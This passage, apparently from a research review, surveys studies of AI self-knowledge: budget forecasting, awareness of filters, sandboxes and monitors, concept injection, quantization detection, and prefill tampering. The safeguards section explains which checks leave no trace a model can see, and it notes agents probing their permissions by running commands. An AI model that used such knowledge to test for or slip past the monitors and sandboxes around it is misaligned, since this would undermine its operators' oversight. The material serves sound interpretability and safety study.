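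Some error is unavoidable because token use varies between runs. When the same agent tried the same problem four times, the highest token count was on average about twice the lowest. But random variation alone would not make most of the forecasts too low. Forecasting can also use many tokens itself. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the task, while GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many.

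Telling agents how much they have already used does not remove the bias. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models on four kinds of task, including software problems and managing a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run to the same model turn by turn, with a summary of its use so far. At each turn the model had to give a range for the remaining budget or declare the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the ranges were more often too low than too high. On runs that succeeded, even the best combination, Gemini 3.1 Pro on the warehouse task, gave a range that contained the true figure only 50% of the time. On runs that eventually failed, models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used.

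The forecasts are still of some use. When Lin and colleagues stopped a run as soon as the model declared the task impossible, they saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, while the success rate dropped by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. On the warehouse task, they compared the models with a simple formula that multiplies the average spending per turn so far by the number of turns left. The models usually predicted storage space better than the formula did, but the formula was often about as good at predicting costs.

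In both studies the models forecast only their own runs, so the results don't show whether an agent can forecast its own runs any better than another model that sees the same files and history.

### Safeguards outside the model

Besides filters and permissions, operators often use a sandbox and a monitor. A sandbox is a closed-off environment that keeps an agent's commands from affecting other systems. A monitor tracks what the agent does and may alert a person. A user might reasonably ask an agent whether any of these are switched on.

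A model's weights normally stay fixed during use, so they can't reflect a change such as someone switching off a filter. Information about a safeguard's current state must then come from the context, either because someone has described it there or because the safeguard has changed something the model processes.

| Safeguard | What may reach the context when it acts | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
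| Filter on requests | Nothing, if it blocks the request before the model runs | Whether it is on, and what it blocks |
| Filter on replies | A replaced or missing reply, if the software keeps this in the history | Whether it checked the replies it let through |
| Permission | An error message such as "permission denied" | Whether the command would work now |
| Sandbox | Failed connections or missing files | Whether the cause is the sandbox or an ordinary outage |
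| Monitor that only records | Nothing | Whether it is running at all |

If a monitor only records, and switching it off changes nothing in the context, the model's activations and answer probabilities are the same either way. The model will therefore report a monitor equally often whether or not one is running, which means an AUROC of 0.5. Better training can't change this, because there is no signal to learn from. The model may still be right most of the time by assuming that companies usually monitor their agents, but its answer would be the same if the monitor failed.

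An agent can sometimes find out more by running commands. If a command succeeds, the agent had permission to run that command at that moment. Testing safeguards this way is risky, however, because an agent that tries to delete a database to check its permissions may delete the database.

None of the experiments on temperature, identity or budgets tested whether a model's reports changed when a filter, permission, sandbox or monitor was switched on and off. The claim about safeguards therefore rests mainly on the argument about weights and context, with some support from measurements of other facts that a model has to get from outside.

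Today's date is one such fact. Parikh asked models for the date twice through OpenRouter, without a system prompt. GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and three other models were right both times, but the newer GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models did not know the date. The difference is probably not due to ability, so something must have supplied the date to the five models that knew it. Parikh could not determine how they got it, or whether it came from the developer or OpenRouter.

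A system prompt can be out of date about a filter, just as it can about numerical precision. If an engineer switches off a filter that checks replies for personal data but leaves its description in the prompt, the model will probably tell users that the filter is on. That answer is false, though sincere in that it agrees with all the information available to the model.

The identity experiments suggest that models readily repeat such statements. But Cai and colleagues found that a model given a false name sometimes contradicted the prompt and named its real developer, presumably because of its training. Training gives a model no comparable information about whether a particular filter is on today, so the model has even less basis for contradicting an outdated prompt.

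A safeguard can also keep running after its description has been removed. One service that Parikh tested charged for 19 more input tokens than other hosts of the same model, which suggests that it added a short prompt of its own. When Parikh sent a system prompt, the surplus fell to one token, as it would if Parikh's prompt had replaced the service's. If an operator described its filters in such a default prompt, a customer could remove the description without affecting the filters.

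Outdated text may even come from another model. Tian studied resellers that start a conversation with an expensive model and secretly switch to a cheaper one. The cheaper model receives the whole history, including anything the first model wrote about its name or permissions. Tian found that it picks up the first model's style. A classifier recognised that DeepSeek's replies were not Claude Sonnet's 97% of the time, but only 72% of the time when DeepSeek had taken over a conversation from Sonnet. Tian did not test whether the second model also repeats the first model's factual claims about itself.

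Users often can't see the text that a model's report is based on, so they can't check it. OpenRouter billed Parikh for 1,247 input tokens when he asked Grok 4.7 a one-line question that came to 12 tokens with GPT-4o. That gap is too large to be explained by differences in how the two models split text into tokens, so most of the 1,247 tokens must be text that someone had added before the question. The billing records indicate that the added text is the same every time, but they don't show what it contains or whether it is still accurate.

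## Noticing a disturbance in its own activations

A monitor that only records does not change a model's activations, but researchers can change them directly while leaving the text as it is. The standard method is concept injection, which Lindsey used on nine Claude models.

### How concept injection works

The experimenter first needs a pattern that stands for a concept, such as bread. Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and recorded the activations at one layer, on the last token before the reply. Lindsey then did the same for other words and subtracted their average:

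v(bread) = a(bread) − mean of a(other words)

The subtraction removes what all these prompts have in common, such as a user wanting to hear about something, and leaves mostly what is specific to bread.

The experimenter then starts a new conversation. The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model and will do so on half the trials. It asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. While the model processes the question and writes its reply, the experimenter adds the pattern to the activations h of each token at a chosen layer:

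h → h + α · v(bread)

Models usually fail to report an injection when its strength α is low, and a high α can make the reply incoherent. For Claude Opus 4.1, injections worked best at strengths of 2 and 4, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. Control trials use the same text without an injection.

A reply counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. This order rules out the possibility that the model inferred the injection from its own earlier text.

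Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The production models, which are the versions Anthropic offers to users, gave no false alarms in 100 control trials. However, a model with a 3% false-alarm rate would still give none in 100 trials about one time in 20.

Opus 4.1 did much worse when Lindsey changed the set-up. It noticed random patterns on only 9 of 100 trials, even at a much higher strength. When the prompt did not mention injections and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", it answered "yes" on 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one. But only 2 of the 50 replies suggested the model had recognised the injected concept. Lindsey cautions that models never encounter injections in training or normal use, so it is unclear how the results carry over to ordinary conditions.

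An injection might simply make a model more likely to say "yes". Lindsey checked this by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, failed a similar check in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026), which tested 40 combinations of layer and strength. Each injection shifted the model towards "yes" by almost the same amount whether the question was about an injected thought or about humans breathing underwater (correlation 0.999), so a "yes" from that model is no evidence of an injection.

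### The forced word

Lindsey also tested whether models use their earlier activations when nobody asks them to introspect. Many interfaces let a user write the beginning of a model's reply, which is called prefilling. Lindsey showed Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated word such as "bread" as the whole reply. Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that, and it usually answered that it was an accident.

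Lindsey then repeated the exchange but injected the pattern for bread into the activations before the forced word. The model accepted the word as intentional more often, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting the pattern after the forced word had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore depends partly on the activations before the word, presumably because they contain something like a plan for the reply.

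This effect was strongest at a layer slightly over halfway through the network. Altering activations at the layer that worked best for reporting injected thoughts had no effect here, and Lindsey concludes that the two abilities use different mechanisms. The experiment also shows that reports of intention can be wrong in a predictable way, since someone who can alter the activations can make a model report that it intended an output it did not choose.

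### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lindsey's 20% combines two abilities, detecting an injection and naming the concept. Naming is weaker evidence of introspection, because the injection itself makes the model likelier to say the concept. A model computes the score z(i) of a possible next token by comparing its final activations h with a stored list of numbers u(i) for that token. If the layers in between changed nothing, the injection would alter the score by

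change in z(i) = α · (u(i) · v)

Lindsey recorded v(bread) just as the model was about to talk about bread, so adding it tends to raise the score of "bread". If that score rises by 5 and the other scores stay the same, the odds of "bread" go up by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. This is called steering, and it works whether or not the question is about injected thoughts.

Nothing comparable links a pattern for bread to the idea of an injection. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore concentrate on detection in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They cite an argument by Morris and Plunkett that detection is the best available test of whether a report depends on the internal state it describes.

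Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested separately whether two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, could detect an injected concept and whether they could name it. They injected 821 concepts at a range of layers and strengths. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection on 53.9% of trials and Llama on 31.7%, leaving out incoherent replies. Correct naming peaked at 13.9% for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. Neither model reported an injection on control trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 5%.

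"Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. The other wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant and common words. The models seem to fall back on a default when they name the wrong concept. Even without any injection, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word. If the models had partial access to the content, they should instead often give a related word, such as "flour" when the concept is bread.

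Lederman and Mahowald also found ways to change naming without changing detection much:

- They replaced the model's earlier "Ok." with the concept word. At one layer, this raised Qwen's correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%, while its detection rate rose by at most 11.4 percentage points at any layer. The out-of-place word caused no false alarms on control trials.
- They stopped the injection when the reply began. Qwen's detection rate barely changed, but at later layers it mentioned the concept much less often.
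- They counted the words before each guess. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words and correct ones after 15 to 43, depending on the layer. This is what one would expect if continued steering gradually pulls the reply towards the concept.

They compare the pattern to Nisbett and Wilson's account of confabulation in people.

Qwen's detection reports are also less specific than the headline rate suggests. At many layers, it said "yes" just as often when asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into a different model. Even at one of the better layers, it said "yes" 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the better layers, it still said "yes" more often to the real question than to any of these others, so a general readiness to agree explains only part of the result.

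In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested how much steering can explain models' naming of injected concepts. They injected concepts into six models that accept both images and text, while showing each a plain grey image. The main prompt described injected thoughts and asked the model to name any it detected. A comparison prompt asked only for the first word that came to mind.

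| Model | Reports an injected concept | Reports a random pattern | Reports and names the concept | Gives the concept as the first word that comes to mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.7% | 0.0% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
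| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0% | 21.3% | 5.3% | Did not follow the prompt |

Qwen3-VL-8B fits Lederman and Mahowald's account well because it often detected an injection but could rarely name the concept. Gemma 3 27B fits less well. It named the concept almost ten times as often when asked about injected thoughts as when asked for the first word that came to mind, and it gave only 3 false alarms in 972 control trials. Steering may still explain more than this comparison suggests. A model that has just reported an injected thought then has to name it, and steering could influence that choice more than its answer to the other question.

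Gemma's success also depended on the order of the questions. Counting near-synonyms as correct, it detected and named the concept on 34.7% of trials when the question about the image came first, and on none when the question about the injection came first. When the researchers added another pattern at a later layer to push the model towards reporting injections, the success rate with the injection question first rose to 38.7%. The information was therefore still inside the model, which had failed to report it.

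### The mechanism behind a "yes"

Macar and colleagues used 500 concepts to trace how Gemma 3 27B detects disturbances in its activations. As in the earlier study of Claude's arithmetic, they used a trained stand-in for parts of the model. The stand-in splits a layer's activity into many features, each of which responds to a particular kind of content.

They found a group of features, which they call gates, that push the model towards answering "No". The gates are most active when nobody has injected anything, so the model answers "No" by default. In the layers just after the injection, they found hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers". Each carrier becomes more active as the injection gets stronger in a particular direction, and suppresses the gates slightly. Some are tied to a subject, such as geology, while others respond to exclamations and changes of topic. If the carriers together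 suppress the gates enough, the model can answer "Yes".

To test this, the researchers reset the most important gates to the values they have without an injection, and detection dropped from 39.5% to 10.1%. They tested naming separately by prefilling the words "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and letting the model finish the sentence. With the same gates reset, correct naming fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Copying gate values from injected runs into runs without an injection made the model report an injection up to 25.1% of the time.

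The researchers also tested whether detection depends only on how far an injection pushes the model towards "yes". They subtracted the pattern for one concept from the pattern for another and injected the difference, first in one direction and then in the other. If only the push towards "yes" mattered, at most one of the two opposite injections could trigger a report. Both triggered reports for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, so the push may contribute but can't be the whole explanation.

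The ability to tell injected trials from control trials comes from later training. Before that training, Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues used published copies of OLMo 3.1 32B from each training stage to see when the ability appears. It first appeared after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. Training on the better answers alone did not produce it.

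Later training also seems to reduce detection. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction responsible for refusals from Gemma 3 27B's activations, detection at a moderate injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3%. They call the increase in false alarms modest, but if one conversation in 100 contained an injection, only about 8% of the modified model's reports of an injection would be correct.

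Prompts can have a similar effect. Macar and colleagues report that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues raised detection in a Qwen model from 0.3% to 39.9% by including accurate information about introspection in the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald also found signs of suppression inside the models. When a model denied an injection, its middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than on control trials, but the last layers reversed this.

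In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out two weaknesses in the work of Macar and colleagues. The stand-in may not match the model's real computation, and another language model graded the replies. Zou, Sun and colleagues designed a task with exact answers. The prompt contains ten labelled tokens, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model must answer with that token's label or "none", and only the first token of its answer counts.

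Three models with 4 to 12 billion weights named the right position on 44% to 66% of injected trials, compared with 10% for guessing. These figures are for concepts the researchers selected because the models located them well. False alarms were much more common than in the free-form experiments. The models wrongly named a position on 11% to 37% of untouched trials on average. Llama 3.1 8B did so on 87% of untouched trials when the labels were digits in shuffled order.

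Zou and colleagues examined attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. They found 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers that affect whether a model reports any position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer that affect which position it reports. They combined gate-head values from an injection at one position with router-head values from an injection at another. The models reported the position the router-head values came from on 38% to 40% of trials, and the position the gate-head values came from on 3% to 5%.

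Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found that switching off entire attention layers hardly affected detection. The two results are probably compatible. Zou and colleagues' task disturbs an earlier token, and only attention can carry information from there to the answer. In the free-form experiments, the injection also covers the tokens at which the model answers. Both studies find that models use largely different components to detect a disturbance than to identify what or where it was.

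Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, question how much access to itself a model needs for such a task. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, disturbed one, and asked the model which it was. They also trained a linear classifier to identify the disturbed sentence from the model's activations. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model performed at chance (11.1%). In the finished base model, the classifier reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

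The classifier did better than chance even on networks with random weights, finding the disturbed sentence 37.2% of the time. A strong disturbance evidently leaves a trace that spreads to later tokens even in an untrained network, so a model only has to learn to use a signal that is already easy to read. Success at this task is therefore weak evidence that a model can report subtler facts, such as why it gave a certain answer. Success also depends on where the disturbance enters, as the finished base model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when the researchers injected the pattern at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

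### Altered activations or altered input

In an experiment with only injected and untouched trials, "someone altered my activations" and "something unusual is going on" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues argue that a correct "yes" therefore doesn't show which of the two the model detected. They added a third condition, "gaslight", in which they leave the activations alone but tell the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept.

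Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the ordinary trials, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But they also labelled many gaslight trials as injections. The models could answer only "injection" or "no disturbance", and neither describes a gaslight trial well, so the researchers also ran a version with a third option for manipulation of the prompt. Llama performed near chance and leaned towards reporting an injection, while Qwen mostly reported no disturbance. Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish the two kinds of manipulation.

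Lindsey's main finding stands despite the objection. The text was identical on injected and control trials, so the reports did depend on the activations. Singh and colleagues dispute that the models recognise an intervention on their activations as an intervention. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size would detect many injections without any self-monitoring. Singh and colleagues don't claim to have shown that models lack self-monitoring, and they expect that training could teach models to separate the two cases. They also accept that a genuine monitor might represent the content of a state without representing where it came from.

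Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection by Lindsey's criteria, which they adopt. The disagreement is therefore partly about definitions. Under either definition, an overseer faces the same problem, because a strange prompt may trigger a report of tampering as readily as real tampering does.

Lindsey found some evidence that models keep injected concepts apart from text. When Lindsey injected an unrelated word across the tokens of a sentence, Claude models could often copy out the sentence correctly and, when asked, name the word they were "thinking about". However, the prompts specified which of the two to report, so the models did not have to work out whether a piece of content came from the text or the injection.

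Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected concepts into Gemma 3 27B's activations and asked it in one prompt what it saw in an image and what thought, if any, was injected. With a plain grey image, the model reported seeing the injected concept on 22.7% of trials. Doubling the injection strength raised this to 51%. When the image showed a different object, the rate at which the model correctly detected and named the injected concept fell from 34.7% to 2.7%.

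Confusion was greatest when the researchers derived the pattern from images and injected it at the tokens that represent the image. Gemma then reported seeing the concept on nearly half of the trials and reported an injection on at most 2%. In one example, it described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra. When the researchers injected random patterns at the same tokens, Gemma reported an injection up to 46% of the time, though these patterns were four times as strong. A disturbance that resembles normal input can thus change what a model reports about the world without the model reporting a disturbance.

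### Dropout and noise

Steering is much less of a problem if the disturbance has no meaning. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, disturbed the activations for a single sentence in two ways. Dropout sets each number x to zero with probability p and enlarges the rest to compensate. Gaussian noise adds a random number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

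- Dropout: x → 0 with probability p, and x → x/(1 − p) otherwise
- Noise: x → x + ε, where ε has mean 0 and standard deviation σ

On average, both methods leave x unchanged. For dropout, the average is p × 0 + (1 − p) × x/(1 − p) = x. Neither pushes the model towards any particular concept.

The researchers tested eight open models with 8 to 36 billion weights. They showed each model two sentences, disturbed its activations on one of them, and asked which sentence they had disturbed. Once the disturbance was strong enough, every model was right at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most models still reached 90% when the disturbed sentence was only three tokens long.

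A disturbance might make the model choose the disturbed sentence whatever the question is. To check, the researchers disturbed one of two sentences and asked an easy question about their content, such as which was about animals. Up to a certain strength of disturbance, the models answered at least 95% of these questions correctly. Stronger disturbances damaged their comprehension, so the researchers stayed below that level in the later experiments. They also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the sentences, to test whether a disturbed sentence merely looks like unlikely text, and ruled this out for most of the models. A model could still be responding to unusual processing in general.

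The task was harder when models saw only one sentence and had to answer yes or no to whether it had been disturbed. Without a disturbance, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths, most models answered "yes" on at least 66% of trials with dropout and 95.9% with noise. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B did poorly. To check again for a bias towards "yes", the researchers asked questions such as whether an English sentence was in French. No model answered "yes" to these more than 17.1% of the time, and six of the eight did so at most 6.4% of the time.

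OLMo 3.1 32B's performance depended heavily on the form of the question. It was good at identifying which of two sentences had been disturbed, but it rarely answered "yes" when asked whether there was a disturbance. Fornasiere and colleagues traced the rare "yes" answers to DPO, which made the model answer "No" more often to any question without a clear answer but did not make it less sensitive to disturbances. The model could locate disturbances better than chance before any post-training, whereas Macar and colleagues found that it could not detect injected concepts until after DPO. The two-sentence task is also easier because the undisturbed sentence provides a comparison. A permanent change to the weights would affect both sentences and so remove that advantage.

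The researchers then asked the models which of the two disturbances had been applied. Two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, became more accurate at identifying both as the strength increased. Qwen3-32B was strongly biased toward answering "dropout", and correctly identified noise at most 14.5% of the time. When the researchers used the labels "masking" and "jitter" instead, it correctly identified noise 86.7% of the time at the highest strength. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern.

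Most of the other models could learn the distinction from a few labelled examples in the prompt, though Llama 3.1 8B stayed near chance. The two Qwen models learned less well when the researchers swapped the labels, which suggests they already associated each disturbance with the right word. Fornasiere and colleagues can't explain this association. The models' technical reports don't mention dropout or noise in training, so the models had presumably read about them but never been exposed to them.

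## Recognising lasting damage and altered output

Lasting damage to a model's weights affects every sentence the model processes, including the question about the damage, so the model has no unaffected sentence for comparison. Suppose a fault changes the weights from W to W + E. For a text t, the model now computes the activations h(W + E, t) instead of h(W, t). The fault's effect is the difference between the two, but the damaged model computes only the first. It can't detect the change unless something in its weights records what its activations normally look like.

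The damage may also affect the report, since a model answers questions about itself with the same layers it uses for everything else. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, avoided this problem by having a healthy model examine a damaged one. They used strong noise to overwrite eight rows of one weight matrix in a copy of Qwen3.5-27B, and the copy then solved none of 200 test problems. They gave the original, undamaged model tools for inspecting the copy and told it only that some values were corrupt.

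The original model first looked for the fault in the earliest layers, but its repairs there failed. It then compared the largest weight in each of many matrices with that matrix's median. The largest weight was 1,397 times the median in the damaged matrix and at most about 162 times the median in the others. After the original capped the most extreme weights, the copy solved 33% of the problems, compared with 58.5% for the original. Smaller models from the same family failed to repair copies of themselves.

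The diagnosis came from measuring weights, not from a self-report. No clean copy was available, but the healthy matrices served as a comparison. Quantization is harder to detect this way because it usually changes all the layers similarly.

### Asking quantized models about themselves

The simplest quantization method, round-to-nearest (RTN), divides the weights into groups, chooses a step size s for each group and rounds every weight w to a multiple of it:

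w → s · round(w / s)

If the largest weight in a group is 0.7, a common 4-bit scheme uses steps of 0.7 / 7 = 0.1, so a weight of 0.234 is rounded to 0.2. With 8 bits the step is 0.7 / 127, or about 0.0055, and the same weight is rounded to 0.2315. GPTQ and AWQ are more careful methods that use sample texts to limit the harm from rounding. GPTQ adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to make up for earlier rounding errors, and AWQ rescales the weights so that the most important ones lose the least precision.

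Izawa and colleagues applied all three methods to four models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They asked each copy whether anyone had modified it internally, whether its weights were quantized, and whether each weight had 16, 8 or 4 bits. They phrased each question in 240 ways and sampled three answers to each phrasing. The yes-or-no prompts stated that both answers were equally likely, and the models had to answer without reasoning first.

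The 8-bit copies gave much the same answers as the 16-bit originals. At 4 bits, some answers shifted, as with Qwen3-8B, but the shifts varied widely between models and quantization methods.

The 8-bit copies had little impairment to notice. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, 8-bit quantization changed the average scores of three of the four models by at most 0.2 points each. Some 4-bit copies scored much worse. Quantizing Qwen3-32B to 4 bits with RTN cut its score from 69.1 to 25.8, but its reports of quantization, averaged over the methods, barely changed.

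Izawa and colleagues compare the failure to anosognosia, a condition in which people with brain damage do not recognise their own impairment, such as a paralysed arm. Some patients become aware of it when they watch a video of themselves. To try an equivalent, the researchers had each copy answer a general question, then asked about its state with that answer still in the context. The reports did not consistently improve. The comparison is limited because the patients have lost an ability to monitor themselves that the models probably never developed.

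### Information that does not reach the answer

A model could hardly have identified its quantization by rereading its own text, because the text contains so little trace of it. Even the classifier trained on generated text was right less than 40% of the time. For Gemma 3 27B, it recognised 47.6% of the 4-bit answers, 36.7% of the 16-bit answers and 29.8% of the 8-bit answers.

The activations contain a much clearer trace of quantization. The linear classifier was nearly perfect just after the first quantized layer. It became less accurate in the last third of the network but stayed above 80%, which means much of the information was still available close to the output. It did equally well when the researchers scaled all activations to the same overall size, so quantization changes the pattern of the activations and not just their strength.

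Izawa and colleagues conclude that the models have the information but no mechanism for reading it out. However, the classifier learned from 6,300 labelled examples taken from all three copies, which gave it the comparison with an undamaged state that a damaged model lacks. Its success shows that an observer who has seen both states can tell them apart, but not that a model could do so from a single state if it were more honest or tried harder.

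Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found a similar gap with temporary changes to activations. In the largest experiment, two models judged whether their computation had been altered, over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs. Their answers had an AUROC of about 0.5007, practically the same as guessing. Linear classifiers using the same models' activations were right 95.8% and 75% of the time. Other researchers have found models that do report some temporary disturbances, so the result may depend on the kind of alteration and the wording of the question.

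One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, always answered that nothing had changed, but it reported lower confidence in that answer when something had changed. Its confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647, so part of the signal reached the output without affecting the yes-or-no answer. After fine-tuning on this kind of alteration, the same model classified all 200 test trials correctly, including 100 with patterns that were not in its training data.

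### Learning to detect quantization

Izawa and colleagues tried training models to recognise quantization, starting with generated text. They fine-tuned the 16-bit originals on three tasks and tested them on new examples:

| Task | Guessing | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the precision behind a single text | 33% | 33–35% | 35–39% |
| Pick which of two texts came from a given precision | 50% | 49–50% | 58–64% |
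| Pick which of three texts came from a given precision | 33% | 34–38% | 61–63% |

The gains came mostly from 4-bit text. When choosing among three texts, the trained models correctly identified the 4-bit one more than 85% of the time, but were right less than half the time when asked for the 8-bit or 16-bit one. A model that always identified the 4-bit text and guessed between the other two would score (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 67%, slightly more than the trained models did.

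A model can therefore learn to recognise the effects of severe quantization when it compares answers side by side, but it can recognise hardly any of them from a single answer. The comparison requires an undamaged copy's answers to the same questions, and an operator who has such a copy can also measure the damage directly by running both copies on a benchmark. The models that judged the answers were themselves undamaged, so a quantized model might do worse.

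Training on activations worked much better at first. For each model, the researchers trained one adapter and attached it to the 16-bit original and to 8-bit and 4-bit copies made with GPTQ. All three received identical prompts, and the adapter had to output the correct precision for each. Accuracy passed 90% within 600 training steps and reached 100%, including on prompt wordings not used in training.

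As a check, the researchers repeated the training for two of the models with three identical 16-bit copies labelled as 16, 8 and 4 bits. Accuracy never rose above chance, so the original adapter must have been using differences between the real 16-, 8- and 4-bit copies.

The adapter failed when the quantization method changed. It labelled 8-bit copies made with AWQ or RTN as 16-bit. Its accuracy also dropped sharply on GPTQ copies that differed only in how many weights shared a step size. An adapter trained on both GPTQ and AWQ did not work on other methods. Izawa and colleagues conclude that each method leaves distinctive traces and that the adapter had learned to match those traces to labels.

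The trained models had not learned a general idea of damage either. When asked about modification or quantization instead of the number of bits, the 8-bit and 4-bit copies answered "yes" more often, but so did the undamaged originals. The training also made the models' answers to ordinary questions too short and slightly lowered their benchmark scores.

A general fault detector has to work on faults that were absent from its training. The adapter is closer to a virus scanner that recognises only the viruses on its list. Its errors on unfamiliar 8-bit copies are also dangerous, because an operator who sees "16-bit" will assume that nothing is wrong. Training on one kind of change can carry over to new examples of it. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), fine-tuned models detected up to 95.5% of injected concepts that were absent from their training, with no false alarms. But a new concept injected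 by the same procedure probably differs less from the training examples than a new quantization method does.

Two quantization methods are also very few examples to generalise from, and an adapter trained on dozens of different faults might do better. Izawa and colleagues suggest having a model memorise the fingerprint of its undamaged state so that it can report any departure from it. This would give the model the comparison it lacks, but a fault could damage the weights that store the fingerprint. The model would also have to distinguish faults from harmless causes of unusual activations, such as an unfamiliar topic. An operator who only needs to know whether the stored weights have changed can compare their checksum (a short code computed from the file) with the original's.

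### Repairing altered text without recognising the alteration

When someone alters a model's output instead of its weights, the evidence is in the text that the model processes next. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested whether models notice such changes while writing. Whenever a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with another word, such as "scarf", and the model continued from the altered text. Each of 19 open models answered 100 simple factual questions with each of 101 replacement words, for 10,100 trials per model.

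Three of the 19 models also served as judges of all the replies, deciding by majority vote. They applied four labels independently, so one reply could receive several:

| Reaction | Share of replies, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Becomes incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word | 62–97% |
| Still gives the correct answer | 12–48% |
| Remarks that a word is out of place | 1–46% |
| States that a word was substituted | 0–1.3% |

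Across all models, fewer than 0.1% of replies stated that a word had been substituted. The judges were lenient, counting a reply even if it placed the substitution in the user's question.

Repairing the text and remarking on the problem are separate abilities. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-14B both gave the correct answer in 48% of their replies, but Phi-4 remarked on the odd word in 1% and Qwen2.5-14B in 46%. When "canoe" replaced "the" as Gemma 4 31B was naming the capital of Australia, the model wrote "Canoeberra" and then corrected it to "Canberra" without mentioning any interference.

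Models that did comment usually confabulated a cause. Qwen2.5-14B attributed "doormat" to a typo by the user, Qwen2.5-72B apologised for "rowboat" as its own mistake, and Gemma 3 27B said it had used "scarf" to be playful. A typo is still a reasonable guess for a model that has no reason to expect tampering. The program also kept replacing words while the models explained, which must have made it harder for them to be clear.

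Cetoli also measured surprisal, which is −ln p for a token that the model gave probability p. In all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after a replacement was 0.06 to 0.54 higher than in an unaltered answer. The largest increase was in gpt-oss-20B, which gave its own next tokens about 1.7 times less probability (e^0.54) but remarked on the odd word in only 13% of its replies. Higher surprisal shows that the altered text disrupted the model's predictions, but an odd word would do that in anyone's text, so it is not evidence that the model recognised a change to its own output.

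Models are better at recognising tampering when they are asked about it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that argued against a model's usual preference on harmless questions, such as whether it prefers indie or blockbuster games. They put the text in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer or in an earlier reply. Models that were simply asked to continue an altered conversation almost never mentioned the change. When asked about tampering afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and gave no false alarms. With the most helpful prompting, it detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning. However, warning models in advance also increased false alarms.

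Here too, repair and recognition did not always occur together. Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without identifying the insertion in 25% of cases when the insertion was in its reasoning, and in 28% when it was in an earlier reply. When the insertion was at the start of its answer, the model more often did the opposite, identifying the text as foreign but still going along with it (28%). Wang and colleagues found that a mismatch in style mainly affected whether models identified an insertion, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether they went along with it.

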